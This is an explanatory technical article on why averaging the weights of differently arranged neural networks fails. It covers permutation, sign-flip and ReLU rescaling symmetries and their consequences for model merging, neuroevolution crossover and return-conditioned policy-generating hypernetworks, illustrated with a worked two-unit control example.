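# Why averaging the weights of differently arranged neural networks fails, and what this means for networks that generate policies

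## Weight vectors, policies and networks that generate networks

Averaging two neural networks means taking the mean of each pair of corresponding weights, the numbers that define the networks. This takes almost no compute and always produces another network of the same size. The new network is often useless even though both originals work well, commonly because the originals do the same job with their internal parts in a different order or at a different scale. This affects people who merge trained models. It also affects people who train one network to generate the weights of another, because a simple way of training the generator pushes it towards unintended averages.

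### A network as a list of numbers

A feedforward network computes its output in stages, from an input layer through one or more hidden layers to an output layer. Each hidden layer consists of hidden units, also called neurons. A hidden unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products, adds one further number (its bias) and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function φ. With two inputs, the unit computes

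h = φ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b).

Two common choices for φ are ReLU, which turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive sums unchanged, and tanh, which maps any sum to a value between −1 and 1. With weights of 0.5 and 3, a bias of 1, and inputs of 2 and −1, the sum is 1 − 3 + 1 = −1, so a ReLU unit outputs 0 and a tanh unit outputs about −0.76. The output layer forms weighted sums of the hidden units' values in the same way, often without applying a φ. A hidden unit's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights therefore together determine what it contributes to the output.

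A network's weight vector, usually written θ, lists all its weights and biases in a fixed order. (The word "weights" commonly covers the biases too; *Generating Neural Networks with Neural Networks* (2018) uses it for every trainable number in a network.) In *Agent Embeddings*, Chang, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2019) used small networks with four inputs, one hidden layer of 30 units and two outputs. Each has 4 × 30 incoming weights, 30 hidden biases, 30 × 2 outgoing weights and 2 output biases, or 212 numbers in all. Each network is a point in a 212-dimensional space, so one can measure the distance between two networks, draw a straight line between them, or find their midpoint (θ_A + θ_B)/2.

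Taking the midpoint pairs the entries only by position. If entry 17 holds the weight from the third input to the fifth hidden unit, averaging treats the fifth hidden units of the two networks as counterparts. Ordinary training gives no reason to expect them to correspond.

The reason goes back to how training starts. If two hidden units in a layer began with identical incoming weights, biases and outgoing weights, they would compute the same value and receive the same correction at every step, so the pair would never be more useful than a single unit. To avoid this, the training program fills the weight vector with random numbers, a step called initialisation. It then measures the network's error with a loss function, computes the gradient (how much the loss would rise or fall with a small change in each weight) and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats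 this thousands of times, starting each step from the weights the last one produced, so the initial weights affect the result. In *Feedforward Neural Network Initialization*, De Castro, Iyoda and colleagues describe the initial weights as a strong influence on both the speed of learning and the quality of the solution.

Chance also affects which unit ends up with which function. In one run, the random starting weights may put hidden unit 5 closest to responding to some useful pattern in the input, and training sharpens that response. In a second run, unit 22 may start closest. *Safe Crossover of Neural Networks Through Neuron Alignment* (Uriot and Izzo, 2020) cites earlier work by Li and colleagues in which networks trained on the same data from different initialisations largely learned the same internal representations, although some units in one network had no clear partner in the other.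 Still, much of the difference between two trained weight vectors can come from which units hold which representations.

Two equally successful networks may also compute different functions, because the training objective often leaves room for many, as Reed and Marks (1999) point out in *Neural Smithing*. Chang and colleagues found that their good networks made different decisions despite having similar internal representations. An average can therefore fail because two networks store the same behaviour differently or because they behave differently to begin with, and we cannot tell which from the failure alone.

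### Policies and returns

The networks in Chang and colleagues' experiments are policies, which map what an agent observes to an action or to a probability for each possible action. The experiments use Cart-Pole, a standard task in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains agents from rewards. The agent must push a cart left or right to keep a pole, hinged to the cart at its base, from falling. At every time step, the policy receives four numbers (the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity) and picks one of the two pushes.

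An episode is one run of the task, from a starting state to an end. In Chang and colleagues' version, an episode ends when the pole tilts more than 12 degrees, the cart leaves the display, or the pole has stayed up for 200 steps. The agent earns a reward of 1 at each step. The return is the total reward over the episode, so here it equals the number of steps survived. More general definitions multiply later rewards by a discount factor, but Faccio, Herrmann and colleagues (2022) note in *Goal-Conditioned Generators of Deep Policies* that the factor can be set to 1 when episodes end anyway.

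Returns vary between episodes because the starting state varies and the policy or the environment may involve chance. Researchers usually want to know the expected return J(θ), the average over all the episodes that the policy with weight vector θ might produce, and they estimate it by running the policy many times. Chang and colleagues used 100 test episodes per network and found that the estimate varied by at most about 5 steps. For comparison, an agent that pushes at random lasts 22 steps on average, and one that always pushes the same way lasts 9.

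J assigns a single return to each weight vector, but many weight vectors have roughly the same return. Chang and colleagues trained 74,000 Cart-Pole networks with different seeds, settings and training times, and 28,889 of them survived between 151 and 200 steps on average. Finding a weight vector with a return in that range therefore has thousands of acceptable answers, even counting only the networks they trained.

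### Hypernetworks

A hypernetwork is a neural network that outputs the weights of another network. In the early 1990s, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed what later became known as fast weight programmers. *Learning To Control Fast-Weight Memories* describes two feedforward networks, the first of which learns to produce context-dependent weight changes for the second. *HyperNetworks* (Ha, Dai and Le, 2016) applied the idea to modern convolutional and recurrent networks, trained the generator and the generated network together by gradient descent, and named the generator a hypernetwork.

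In one of their experiments, a hypernetwork produced the 12,544 weights in the second layer of a small image classifier for handwritten digits. The hypernetwork had 4,240 trainable numbers of its own and took four numbers as input. The classifier reached 99.24% accuracy on the test images, against 99.28% with ordinary training. Ordinary training adjusts the classifier's weights directly. With a hypernetwork, as *A Brief Review of Hypernetworks in Deep Learning* (2023) explains, training adjusts the hypernetwork's weights, which determine the classifier's weights.

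The arrangement of a single network's hidden units (their order, and the scale and sign of their weights) hardly matters as long as a hypernetwork produces one network. It starts to matter when the same hypernetwork must produce many, which is what conditioning is for. To condition a hypernetwork is to give it an extra input c that says which network to produce, so that

θ = G(c)

and different values of c give different weight vectors. The extra input can describe the task. Rezaei-Shoshtari, Morissette and colleagues (2022), in *Hypernetworks for Zero-shot Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, supply the speed at which a simulated body should move, or the length of its torso, and obtain a policy for that case without further training.

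The extra input can also be a desired return. A hypernetwork that receives such a command and outputs a policy is a policy generator. On Cart-Pole, a command of 150 should give a policy that keeps the pole up for 150 steps on average, and a command of 200 should give one that keeps it up until the time limit. Commands for mediocre returns are useful because an agent has plenty of mediocre policies early in training, and a generator that learns how weights change between a return of 50 and a return of 100 may be able to produce a policy that reaches 150.

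Faccio and colleagues built a generator of this kind for policies with two hidden layers of 256 units each. The connections between those two layers alone have 65,536 weights, too many to produce comfortably at once, so their hypernetwork produces each weight matrix in small blocks. Each block has its own short list of learned numbers that identifies it. The system appends the commanded return to that list and feeds both to a shared network, which outputs the block. It then joins the blocks into full matrices. In their experiments, a single generator could produce policies for any return that had occurred in training.

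The choice of loss for training the generator makes a large difference. The loss can depend on how the generated network behaves, as it does for Ha and colleagues, and then the arrangement of the weights doesn't matter as long as the behaviour is right. Or the loss can compare the generated weight vector, number by number, with that of an existing policy. This comparison is simpler to set up, but it introduces weight averaging.

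### Where weights get averaged

In model merging, people deliberately average the weights of two or more trained networks of the same size. They want a single network that combines the originals, without having to run them all or train a new one. In *A Survey of Weight Space Learning*, Han, Wang and colleagues (2026) treat merging as part of a growing field that uses trained weights as data. They call it crucial, for both merging and weight generation, to account for changes to a weight vector that leave the network's function unchanged.

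A generator trained with squared error averages policies' weights even if nobody chose to average them. Suppose a program has stored many policies and their returns, and trains a hypernetwork to produce a policy's weight vector from its return. If two stored policies both have a return of 150, the hypernetwork has two targets for the same input, and the output that minimizes the total squared error is the mean of the two weight vectors. In *Upside Down Reinforcement Learning with Policy Generators*, Di Ventura, Ashley and colleagues (2025) train a generator on stored policies in this way, and acknowledge that the mean policy isn't guaranteed to have the same return as the policies it averages.

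The oldest of the three settings is neuroevolution, in which a program keeps a population of weight vectors, scores each one, lets the better ones produce offspring and discards the worst. Mutation produces offspring by adding random changes to one parent, and crossover does so by combining two parents. Whitley, Dominic and colleagues (1993), in *Genetic Reinforcement Learning for Neurocontrol Problems*, evolved pole-balancing policies with five hidden units and 35 weights each, and they used two even smaller networks to explain the problem with crossover. One network computes subfunction A in its first hidden unit and subfunction B in its second, and the other swaps them. Both networks work, but a child that takes one hidden unit from each may well compute A twice and B not at all. Whitley and colleagues added that the parents' weights may also differ in scale, which damages the offspring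 in a similar way.

The problem went by several names. Radcliffe (1993), in *Genetic Set Recombination and its Application to Neural Network Topology Optimisation*, called it the permutation problem. Hancock (1992), in *Genetic algorithms and permutation problems*, used both that name and the one that became standard, competing conventions, where a convention is one way of assigning jobs to hidden units. Stanley and Miikkulainen (2002), in *Evolving Neural Networks through Augmenting Topologies*, traced the problem back to a 1989 paper by Montana and Davis and gave what is probably its clearest illustration. In their example, crossing a network that has hidden units [A, B, C] with one that has [C, B, A] can produce [C, B, C], which loses a third of the parents' information.

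This kind of crossover copies weights without averaging them. A variant called arithmetic crossover does average them, and its child is arguably worse, since the first and third hidden units are now blends of A and C. Uriot and Izzo tried arithmetic crossover on pairs of image classifiers and found that the offspring kept far more of what their parents could do when the parents' hidden units were matched up first.

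These examples may overstate how much competing conventions harmed neuroevolution in practice. In Hancock's tests, on a simulated task of specifying a network's structure, simple crossover did fairly well, and performance dropped when Hancock removed the permutation problem entirely. Whitley and colleagues also got competitive results without matching hidden units, using a small population and relying heavily on mutation. Reed and Marks offer a plausible explanation. Once a cluster of compatible networks forms in the population, its members are more likely to produce good offspring and tend to take over, so selection removes the rival conventions along with the failed networks. Averaging two finished networks, or fitting a generator to a fixed store of policies, has no such selection step, so a bad average is not discarded in favor of a better candidate.

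Several solutions can be equally good while their mean is not a solution. The equation x² = 4 has the solutions 2 and −2. Their mean, 0, has the smallest total squared distance to both but does not solve the equation. Answering with the mean in such a case is called mode averaging. With neural networks, this can happen even when the two solutions behave identically. Two policies can take the same action in every state and collect the same return in every episode, and differ only in the arrangement of their hidden units. The midpoint of their weight vectors is a third weight vector with its own function, and knowing that J(θ_A) and J(θ_B) are both 200 is not enough to determine its return.

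## How many arrangements one network has, and how far apart they lie

The hidden units in a layer can be reordered without changing the network's behavior, provided each keeps its own incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights. A policy of the size that Faccio and colleagues generate therefore has about 10¹⁰¹⁴ weight vectors that behave identically. Two of these chosen at random usually lie as far apart as the weight vectors of two unrelated policies. ReLU networks have even more equivalent weight vectors, and there is no limit to how far apart these can lie.

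### Reordering hidden units

Let Wₗ be the matrix of weights leading into layer l, with one row for each unit in that layer and one column for each unit in the layer before. Let bₗ be the layer's biases and hₗ its outputs, so that hₗ = φ(Wₗhₗ₋₁ + bₗ), where h₀ is the input x. A permutation matrix P consists of zeros and ones, with a single one in each row and each column. Multiplying a list of numbers by P reorders the list, and multiplying the result by the transpose Pᵀ restores the old order. Piven, Eitan and colleagues (2026), in *Permutation-Equivariant Flow Matching for Alignment-Free Neural Weight Generation*, write the reordering of a whole network as

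W′ₗ = PₗWₗPₗ₋₁ᵀ and b′ₗ = Pₗbₗ.

The Pₗ on the left reorders the rows, so each unit's incoming weights and bias move with it to its new position. The Pₗ₋₁ᵀ on the right reorders the columns to match the previous layer's new order. The inputs and outputs must keep their order (if a policy takes the pole's angle as its third input, the angle must stay third), so the first and last permutations are the identity, which leaves the order unchanged.

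To see that the function survives, follow the numbers through the first two layers. The sums in the first hidden layer are now P₁(W₁x + b₁). The activation function φ acts on each number separately and is the same for every unit, so one can reorder before or after applying it:

φ(P₁(W₁x + b₁)) = P₁φ(W₁x + b₁) = P₁h₁.

The next layer multiplies P₁h₁ by P₂W₂P₁ᵀ and adds P₂b₂. Since P₁ᵀP₁ is the identity, the first reordering cancels, leaving P₂(W₂h₁ + b₂), the old sums in a new order. The same happens at every layer until the output, which keeps its original order. If half the units in a layer used tanh and the other half ReLU, only units with the same activation function could swap positions.

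Tanh allows one more change, because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). Reversing the signs of a unit's incoming weights and bias reverses the sign of its output, and reversing the signs of its outgoing weights as well cancels the effect.

A layer of H units can be ordered in H! ways, and if the units use tanh, there are also 2ᴴ combinations of signs. The counts for separate layers multiply. Reed and Marks give the example of a single layer of ten tanh units, which has 2¹⁰ × 10!, or about 3.7 billion, equivalent weight vectors. Faccio and colleagues' policies have two layers of 256 tanh units, so there are (256!)², or about 10¹⁰¹⁴, orders, and the 2⁵¹² sign combinations raise the total to about 10¹¹⁶⁸.

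Training does not favour any of the orders. Piven and colleagues explain that the usual random initialisation is exactly as likely to produce a given weight vector as any reordered version of it, and that with the usual training algorithms, reordering the starting weights reorders the final weights in the same way. So even if two independent runs learned the same function, the chance that they stored it in the same order would be one in (256!)².

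### The distance between two copies

Suppose θ′ is a copy of θ with its hidden units in a random order. The squared distance between them is

‖θ − θ′‖² = ‖θ‖² + ‖θ′‖² − 2θ·θ′,

where ‖θ‖ is the length of the vector and θ·θ′ is the dot product, the sum of the products of corresponding entries. Reordering moves the entries around without altering them, so the two lengths are equal. Everything depends on the dot product.

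If the d entries of θ are independent, with mean zero and variance σ², the squared length of θ is about dσ². A random reordering leaves on average just one unit per layer in its old place, so nearly every product in θ·θ′ multiplies two unrelated weights. Positive and negative products mostly cancel, and their sum typically has a size of only about σ²√d, which is 1/√d of the squared length. For the 65,536 weights between the hidden layers of Faccio and colleagues' policies, that fraction is 1/256, or about 0.4%. The two vectors are therefore almost at right angles, and the distance between them is about √2, or 1.4, times the length of θ.

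Two unrelated weight vectors of the same length would be as far apart as two arrangements of one network, so plain distance in weight space does not show whether two policies are identical or completely different.

Some copies are much closer. Swapping two units in the first hidden layer changes only 2 of the 256 columns in the middle matrix, which moves that matrix by about an eighth of its length. Other copies are further away. Flipping the sign of every unit in the first layer reverses the sign of the whole middle matrix, which puts the copy almost two lengths from the original. Reordering and sign flips alone can't move a copy more than two lengths away, because neither changes the length of the weight vector. All the copies therefore lie on one sphere, as Chen, Lu and Hecht-Nielsen (1993) note in *On the Geometry of Feedforward Neural Network Error Surfaces*.

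The figure of 1.4 also depends on the entries being independent with zero mean, which may not hold after training. For instance, if all units in a layer have similar biases, reordering barely changes the biases. When such shared patterns make up a fifth of the squared length, the distance for a typical reordering falls only to about 1.26 lengths.

### Rescaling in ReLU networks

ReLU has no sign-flip symmetry, but it has a symmetry of its own. For any positive number α, ReLU(αz) = α·ReLU(z): positive sums grow by the factor α, and negative sums give zero either way. A unit with incoming weights w, bias b and outgoing weights a therefore contributes the same as one with weights αw, αb and a/α:

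(a/α)·ReLU(αw·x + αb) = a·ReLU(w·x + b).

The bias has to change along with the incoming weights, as in the version of the formula in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026). If only the weights grew, the unit would switch on at different inputs.

Suppose a unit has incoming weights of 0.5 and 3, a bias of 1 and an outgoing weight of 2. For inputs of 2 and 1, its sum is 5 and it contributes 10 to the output. Scaling with α = 10 changes the incoming weights to 5 and 30, the bias to 10 and the outgoing weight to 0.2. The sum is now 50, but the contribution is still 10. The vector of the unit's four parameters has moved by about 29, although its original length was only 3.8.

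Reordering gives a huge but finite set of separate points. Rescaling is continuous, because α can be any positive number, so each weight vector lies on a continuous surface of equivalent ones, with one free direction for every hidden unit. The surface is unbounded, because the incoming weights grow without limit as α grows, and the outgoing weights do so as α shrinks toward zero. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (Zhao, Dehmamy and colleagues, 2025) uses this to construct equivalent solutions arbitrarily far apart.

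Ordinary training probably doesn't move far along these surfaces. The loss is constant in the rescaling direction, so the gradient has no component along it. With very small gradient steps, the squared length of a unit's incoming weights and bias, minus the squared length of its outgoing weights, therefore stays at its initial value. Real training uses larger steps and often other algorithms, so this holds only approximately. Two ReLU networks with the same kind of initialisation may therefore differ moderately in scale, while networks from different sources can differ much more.

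### What "weight scaling" means for a tanh policy

Tanh networks have no rescaling symmetry. If a tanh unit's input sum is 1 and its outgoing weight is 1, it contributes tanh(1), or 0.76, to the next layer. Doubling the incoming weights and bias and halving the outgoing weight changes this to tanh(2)/2, or 0.48, and no other scaling of the outgoing weight would restore the original contribution for all inputs. *Affine symmetries and neural network identifiability* (2020) proves that the sign flip is tanh's only non-trivial symmetry of this kind.

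Papers on policy generators do not clearly distinguish the scaling symmetries of ReLU and tanh networks. Di Ventura and colleagues list the order of the neurons and "weight scaling" as ways the weights of a policy may differ in arrangement, but they cite Chen and colleagues, whose paper is about permutations and sign flips in tanh networks. Faccio and colleagues also mention "scalings of the weight matrices", although their own policies use tanh. Weight scaling is an exact symmetry in a ReLU policy, giving infinitely many equivalent settings, whereas in a tanh policy only multiplication by −1 leaves the function unchanged.

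The difference may be small, though, because tanh is nearly a straight line close to zero, so rescaling a unit whose sums stay small barely changes its contribution. At a sum of 0.1, doubling the unit's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights changes the contribution by about 1%. A tanh policy with small weights can therefore have near-copies at other scales, which the count of 10¹¹⁶⁸ does not include.

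### Whether there are other symmetries

The counts so far are only lower limits unless reordering and sign flips are the only ways to change the weights without changing the network's function. Robert Hecht-Nielsen asked in 1990 whether there are others. According to *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025), he also proved that weight space contains a "minimal search set", a region in which no two points are related by symmetry. A training program could in principle search only that region. The gain seems modest. In *Feed-forward Neural Networks and Minimal Search Space Learning*, Neruda confined an evolutionary search to one of the k! orderings of k hidden units, and it was about twice as fast.

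In 1992, Héctor Sussmann showed that if two tanh networks with one hidden layer compute the same function and neither has a redundant unit, one can be turned into the other by swapping units and flipping signs. A year later, Chen and colleagues showed that for networks with several hidden layers, these swaps and flips form a group, meaning that any combination of them is another symmetry and each can be undone. *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks* (Farrugia-Roberts, 2023) summarises their result as showing that every analytic (very smooth) transformation of the whole weight space that preserves all functions is a combination of swaps and flips. This result covers only transformations that work for every weight vector at once, so it doesn't rule out extra equivalents for a particular vector.

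Charles Fefferman closed most of that gap for networks with several hidden layers in 1994. *Neural network identifiability for a family of sigmoidal nonlinearities* (2019) describes his theorem that two tanh networks computing the same function must be identical except for the order of their neurons and the signs of their weights, under conditions broad enough to include "generic" networks. A typical policy of the size in Faccio and colleagues' work therefore has 10¹¹⁶⁸ exact copies in total.

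Kurková and Kainen (1994), in *Functionally Equivalent Feedforward Neural Networks*, returned to a single hidden layer but allowed a much wider choice of activation functions. Neruda states their theorem for functions that are bounded, not constant, and level off at both ends. Reordering the hidden units is the only way to change the weights without changing the network's function exactly when the activation function φ has neither of two properties. The first is self-affinity, which roughly means that φ can be rewritten as a shifted or rescaled version of itself. Tanh has this property because flipping the sign of its input flips the sign of its output. The second is affine recursiveness, which roughly means that a combination of several shifted and rescaled copies of φ can replace one copy, as happens with polynomials. Faccio and colleagues cite the paper for "scalings", which is odd because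 the theorem does not apply to ReLU, which grows without limit.

All these results exclude networks with redundant units. Farrugia-Roberts lists the cases for one hidden layer of tanh units: a unit with zero outgoing weights, a unit with zero incoming weights, or two units whose incoming weights and biases are equal or exactly opposite. Two identical units with outgoing weights of 1 and 1 contribute the same as they would with 1,001 and −999, so even tanh copies can lie arbitrarily far apart. Farrugia-Roberts also proves that a path connects any two of these copies without changing the function, and that it needs at most seven straight segments if half the units are superfluous. Exactly redundant networks make up a vanishing share of weight space, but training doesn't pick points at random, and Farrugia-Roberts suggests that it may favour such simple solutions. A policy with 512 hidden units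 and an easy task may well end up close to such a network.

Two trained networks also never compute exactly the same function, and the classical theorems cover only exact matches. *Irreducible shallow tanh neural networks are a manifold* (Bioli, Gonnella and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a sequence of tanh networks with one hidden layer converges in function to a network with the same number of units, none of them redundant, the weights in the sequence stay bounded. Together with Sussmann's theorem, this implies that the weight vectors approach the set of exact copies, so networks that behave similarly enough must also have similar weights, up to order and signs. The theorem does not specify how close the functions must be, and it requires them to match on a whole region of inputs, whereas a policy may only ever encounter a thin slice of the possible states.

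ReLU networks can have additional equivalences, which Zhao and colleagues' survey calls "hidden symmetries". For example, a unit in the second hidden layer receives only values of zero or more from the ReLU units before it. If all its incoming weights and its bias are negative, it always outputs zero, and changing those weights has no effect as long as they stay negative. However, Zhao and colleagues cite a proof by Grigsby and colleagues that when every hidden layer is wider than the input, as in most small control policies, a substantial set of weight vectors has no symmetries beyond reordering and rescaling. Grigsby and colleagues also found by experiment that hidden symmetries become rarer in wider networks and more common in deeper ones.

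A policy's output layer can add another symmetry. Policies that choose among a few actions often turn their outputs into probabilities with the softmax function, which depends only on the differences between outputs. Adding the same numbers to the weights of every output unit therefore leaves all the probabilities unchanged. These numbers can take any value, so the symmetry is continuous and unbounded, even in a tanh policy.

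### Normalisation and attention

Larger networks often contain normalisation layers, which affect how the weights can be rescaled without changing the network's output. Batch normalisation subtracts from each unit's sum its average over a batch of examples, then divides by its standard deviation. Multiplying the unit's incoming weights by α multiplies both the sum and the standard deviation by α, so the factor cancels and the outgoing weights can stay as they are. This holds for any activation function, so even a tanh network has a scaling symmetry if it uses batch normalisation. After training, the layer uses a stored average and standard deviation, which must be multiplied by the same factor for the output to stay the same. Layer normalisation instead computes its average and standard deviation across the units of a layer, so only a factor common to the whole layer cancels.

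Attention, the central component of transformers, has far more freedom. An attention head multiplies its input by one matrix to get queries and by another to get keys, and uses only the dot products of queries with keys. Zhao and colleagues show that, in the standard form, multiplying the query matrix by the inverse of any invertible matrix g and the key matrix by the transpose of g leaves every dot product unchanged. With queries and keys of 64 numbers each, that gives 4,096 free directions per head, compared with one for a ReLU unit. The matrices that produce and read out the head's values have a similar freedom, and whole heads can be reordered.

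Other parts of a transformer reduce the number of possible arrangements. Residual connections add the output of one layer to that of an earlier one, entry by entry, so all the layers they join must share a single order. Kozyra and Bronstein (2026), in *Interfaces and Modules*, work out these constraints automatically from a network's code. ResNet-18, a common image classifier with 20 convolutional layers, has only 12 orders that one can choose independently. GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million weights, has 301. The widths they list imply that it has roughly 10 to the power of 140,000 arrangements by reordering alone. It is hard to list the permitted changes correctly by hand. Kozyra and Bronstein point out that an earlier method for representing transformers as graphs allowed some reorderings that change the function and excluded others that leave it unchanged.

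## What the average of two equivalent policies does: a worked example

A policy with two hidden units and a single number to control is enough to show how averaging can go wrong. Let x(t) be an object's position at step t, and let it move according to

x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + a(t),

where a(t) is the policy's action. The object starts at x(0) = 1 and should stay close to 0, but without any action it moves 20% further away at every step. An episode lasts 10 steps, and the return is minus the sum of x(t)² for t = 0 to 9. The starting position alone costs 1, so no policy can do better than −1.

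The policy a = −x does almost that well. Each step moves the object to a fifth of its previous position, so it passes through 1, 0.2, 0.04 and so on, and the return is −1.04.

Since a ReLU unit outputs nothing when its sum is negative, the policy needs one unit for each side of zero. Unit 1 has an incoming weight of 1 and an outgoing weight of −1, and it acts when x is positive. Unit 2 has an incoming weight of −1 and an outgoing weight of 1, and it acts when x is negative. With all biases at zero, the action is

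a = −ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) = −x.

With the incoming weights listed first, the weight vector is (1, −1, −1, 1). Swapping the two units gives (−1, 1, 1, −1), which produces the same action at every position and therefore the same return. But each entry is the negative of the original, so the two vectors average to (0, 0, 0, 0). The averaged policy never acts, the object drifts to 5.16 by the last step counted in the return, and the return is −84.9.

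Networks near the middle of the line between the two also do badly. Under the policy a = −kx, where k is the gain, each step multiplies the position by 1.2 − k, so the object approaches zero only if k is between 0.2 and 2.2. At a fraction s of the way from one network to the other, the gain is (1 − 2s)². A quarter of the way along, the gain is already down to 0.25, and the return is −6.6.

Further training by gradient descent can't fix the averaged policy, because the gradient is exactly zero. Slightly changing an outgoing weight has no effect while the hidden units output zero, and slightly changing an incoming weight has no effect while the outgoing weights are zero.

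*Robot Fleet Learning via Policy Merging* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives a close parallel for linear controllers with a memory. Such a controller updates its memory from each observation and computes its action from the memory. Reversing the signs of the weights into and out of the memory does not change its actions. But averaging the original and reversed versions sets both groups of weights to zero, so the controller ignores its observations and does nothing, which cannot stabilise an unstable system. Matching up units before averaging would not help if the memory is a single number, because there is nothing to reorder.

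Something similar can happen when a program fits a probability distribution over weights. In *Variational Inference Failures Under Model Symmetries*, Gelberg, van der Ouderaa and colleagues (2024) used a two-unit ReLU network whose correct incoming weights were either (α, −α) or (−α, α). When they fitted a distribution with a single peak, the peak settled between the two solutions. In a separate test with two bell curves, this happened only when the curves were less than about five standard deviations apart; when they were farther apart, the peak settled on one of them. A plain average lands in the middle however far apart the solutions are.

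### Averaging with a rescaled copy

Now keep the units in their original order and rescale them. Multiplying both incoming weights by a positive number c and dividing both outgoing weights by c gives (c, −c, −1/c, 1/c), which still computes a = −x. The average of this network and the original has incoming weights of size (1 + c)/2 and outgoing weights of size (1 + 1/c)/2. Its gain is the product of the two:

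k = (2 + c + 1/c)/4.

Because c + 1/c is never less than 2, the gain is never less than 1, so the averaged policy reacts at least as strongly as the two original policies. At c = 4 the gain is 1.56. The object overshoots slightly and the return is −1.15, so averaging does little harm. At c = 10 the gain is 3.03, and each step moves the object to the other side of zero, 1.8 times as far out as before. By the last step that counts toward the return, the object is at −225, and the return is about −72,000. Above c = 6.65, the gain exceeds 2.2 and each step leaves the object farther from zero.

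| Policy | Incoming weights | Outgoing weights | Gain | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1, −1 | −1, 1 | 1 | −1.04 |
| Average with swapped copy | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | −84.9 |
| Average with copy rescaled by 4 | 2.5, −2.5 | −0.625, 0.625 | 1.56 | −1.15 |
| Average with copy rescaled by 10 | 5.5, −5.5 | −0.55, 0.55 | 3.03 | −72,000 |
| Average with copy swapped and rescaled by 4 | −1.5, 1.5 | −0.375, 0.375 | −0.56 | −39,700 |

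The last row combines the two changes. Rescaling by 4 alone is nearly harmless, and swapping alone incurs a cost of about 84. Together they produce a policy with a negative gain, which does far worse than doing nothing because it pushes the object away from zero.

An averaged policy can also outperform both its parents by chance. At c = 2.38, its gain is 1.2, the best possible for this system, and its return is −1.00. A good return from one averaged policy is therefore weak evidence that its parents had the same arrangement.

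The damage from rescaling has no upper limit, since the gain grows roughly as c/4. In their paper on mode connectivity, Zhao and colleagues prove a similar result for a broad class of networks with a rescaling symmetry between the last two layers. For any level of loss, some pair of perfect solutions has a point with higher loss on the straight line between them. They also show that the loss stays bounded if the weights do, and suggest that ordinary training may reach only a small part of the set of solutions.

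A factor of 10 may be rare between similar training runs. Wang and colleagues trained recurrent policies repeatedly on the same data and found that the overall size of each layer's weights generally differed by less than 1%. Individual units could still differ by more, because some can grow while others shrink, leaving the layer's overall size unchanged. *Deep Networks on Toroids* (2022) describes a way to remove the freedom to rescale units, by dividing each unit's incoming weights and bias by the length of its incoming weight vector and multiplying its outgoing weights by the same number. In the example, this turns every rescaled copy back into the original.

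### Averaging over every order of a layer

If we swap two units in a larger layer and average the new weights with the original ones, both units end up with the same incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights, so a single unit with doubled outgoing weights could replace them. Brea, Simsek and colleagues (2019) extend this to repeated merging in *Weight-space symmetry in deep networks gives rise to permutation saddles*. If K units in a layer of n have merged into others, the layer behaves like one with n − K units.

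Averaging over every possible order merges them all. Suppose a network has one hidden layer of H units, and unit j has incoming weights wⱼ, bias bⱼ and outgoing weights aⱼ. Across the H! orders, each unit occupies each position equally often, (H − 1)! times. Every position in the average therefore holds the same unit, with the mean incoming weights w̄, the mean bias b̄ and the mean outgoing weights ā. Apart from the output biases, the layer contributes

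H·ā·φ(w̄·x + b̄),

which is what one unit with outgoing weights Hā would contribute. With several hidden layers, averaging over the orders of all of them reduces each to a single number, whether it has 2 units or 256.

A single well-chosen unit is enough for some tasks. In the example, unit 1 alone could achieve a return of −1.04, because an object that starts at 1 never crosses zero under the original policy. But the mean of all the units is not such a unit. The two-unit layer has only two orders, and averaging them gives the zero policy from before.

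The result is even worse for tanh layers if the average also includes every combination of signs. Each weight then appears equally often with a plus and a minus, so all the weights into and out of the hidden units average to zero. Only the output biases remain, and the policy gives the same output whatever it observes. On Cart-Pole, if it picks the action with the larger output, it always pushes the cart the same way and soon drops the pole.

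Gradient descent can't separate the merged units, just as it can't separate units that start out identical. Ziyin (2023), in *Symmetry Induces Structure and Constraint of Learning*, proves that this holds however the program samples its data. Adding independent random noise to the gradients can separate the units. Averaging can make different units identical in one step, whereas *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2021) proves that training with infinitely small steps can't do so in any finite time if all the units start out different.

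### Averaging actions instead of weights

Averaging the two policies' actions would have kept the return at −1.04. Both policies choose −x at position x, so their average action is also −x. This holds whether the second policy is a swapped copy, a rescaled copy or both.

The difference arises because a unit's effect depends on the product of its incoming and outgoing weights, and averaging the weights does not generally average their products. With c = 10, unit 1 has weights of size 1 and 1 in the original, and 10 and 0.1 in the copy. Both products are 1, so their mean is 1, but averaging the weights first gives 5.5 and 0.55, whose product is 3.03.

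Averaging the weights gives exactly the same result as averaging the outputs when the output is linear in the weights that differ. This is true of two networks that have identical hidden units in the same order and differ only in their outgoing weights and output biases. It is also true of policies with no hidden units, such as a = −kx, where k is the only weight. Wang and colleagues point out that such a linear policy has no symmetries, and in their tests the direct average of several linear policies sometimes matched a policy trained on all the data together.

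For other policies, averaging actions means running every network at every step. Another option is to put the hidden layers of two networks side by side and halve the outgoing weights. In the example, this gives a four-unit network that computes the mean action exactly, but the network grows with each policy added. A third option is to train a new network of the original size on the behaviour of the others. Uriot and Izzo cite a neuroevolution method by Gangwani and Peng that takes this approach. A child policy learns by imitation to combine the strengths of its two parents.

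Averaging actions is safe here only because the two policies output the same actions. If one policy steers left around an obstacle and the other steers right, the mean action may lead straight into it.

### What the example leaves out

The example uses exact copies, whereas two separately trained policies usually also behave differently. *Understanding the Impact of Entropy on Policy Optimization* (Ahmed, Le Roux and colleagues, 2019) gives a case where this difference in behavior is enough to cause the failure. An agent starts in one corner of a 5 × 5 grid and can collect a reward by always moving right or a larger one by always moving down. Its policy has no hidden units to reorder, only a separate set of action weights for each square. Even so, returns drop sharply partway along the straight line between the two solutions, probably because a policy that mixes the two directions often reaches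 neither reward. Aligning hidden units cannot prevent this kind of drop.

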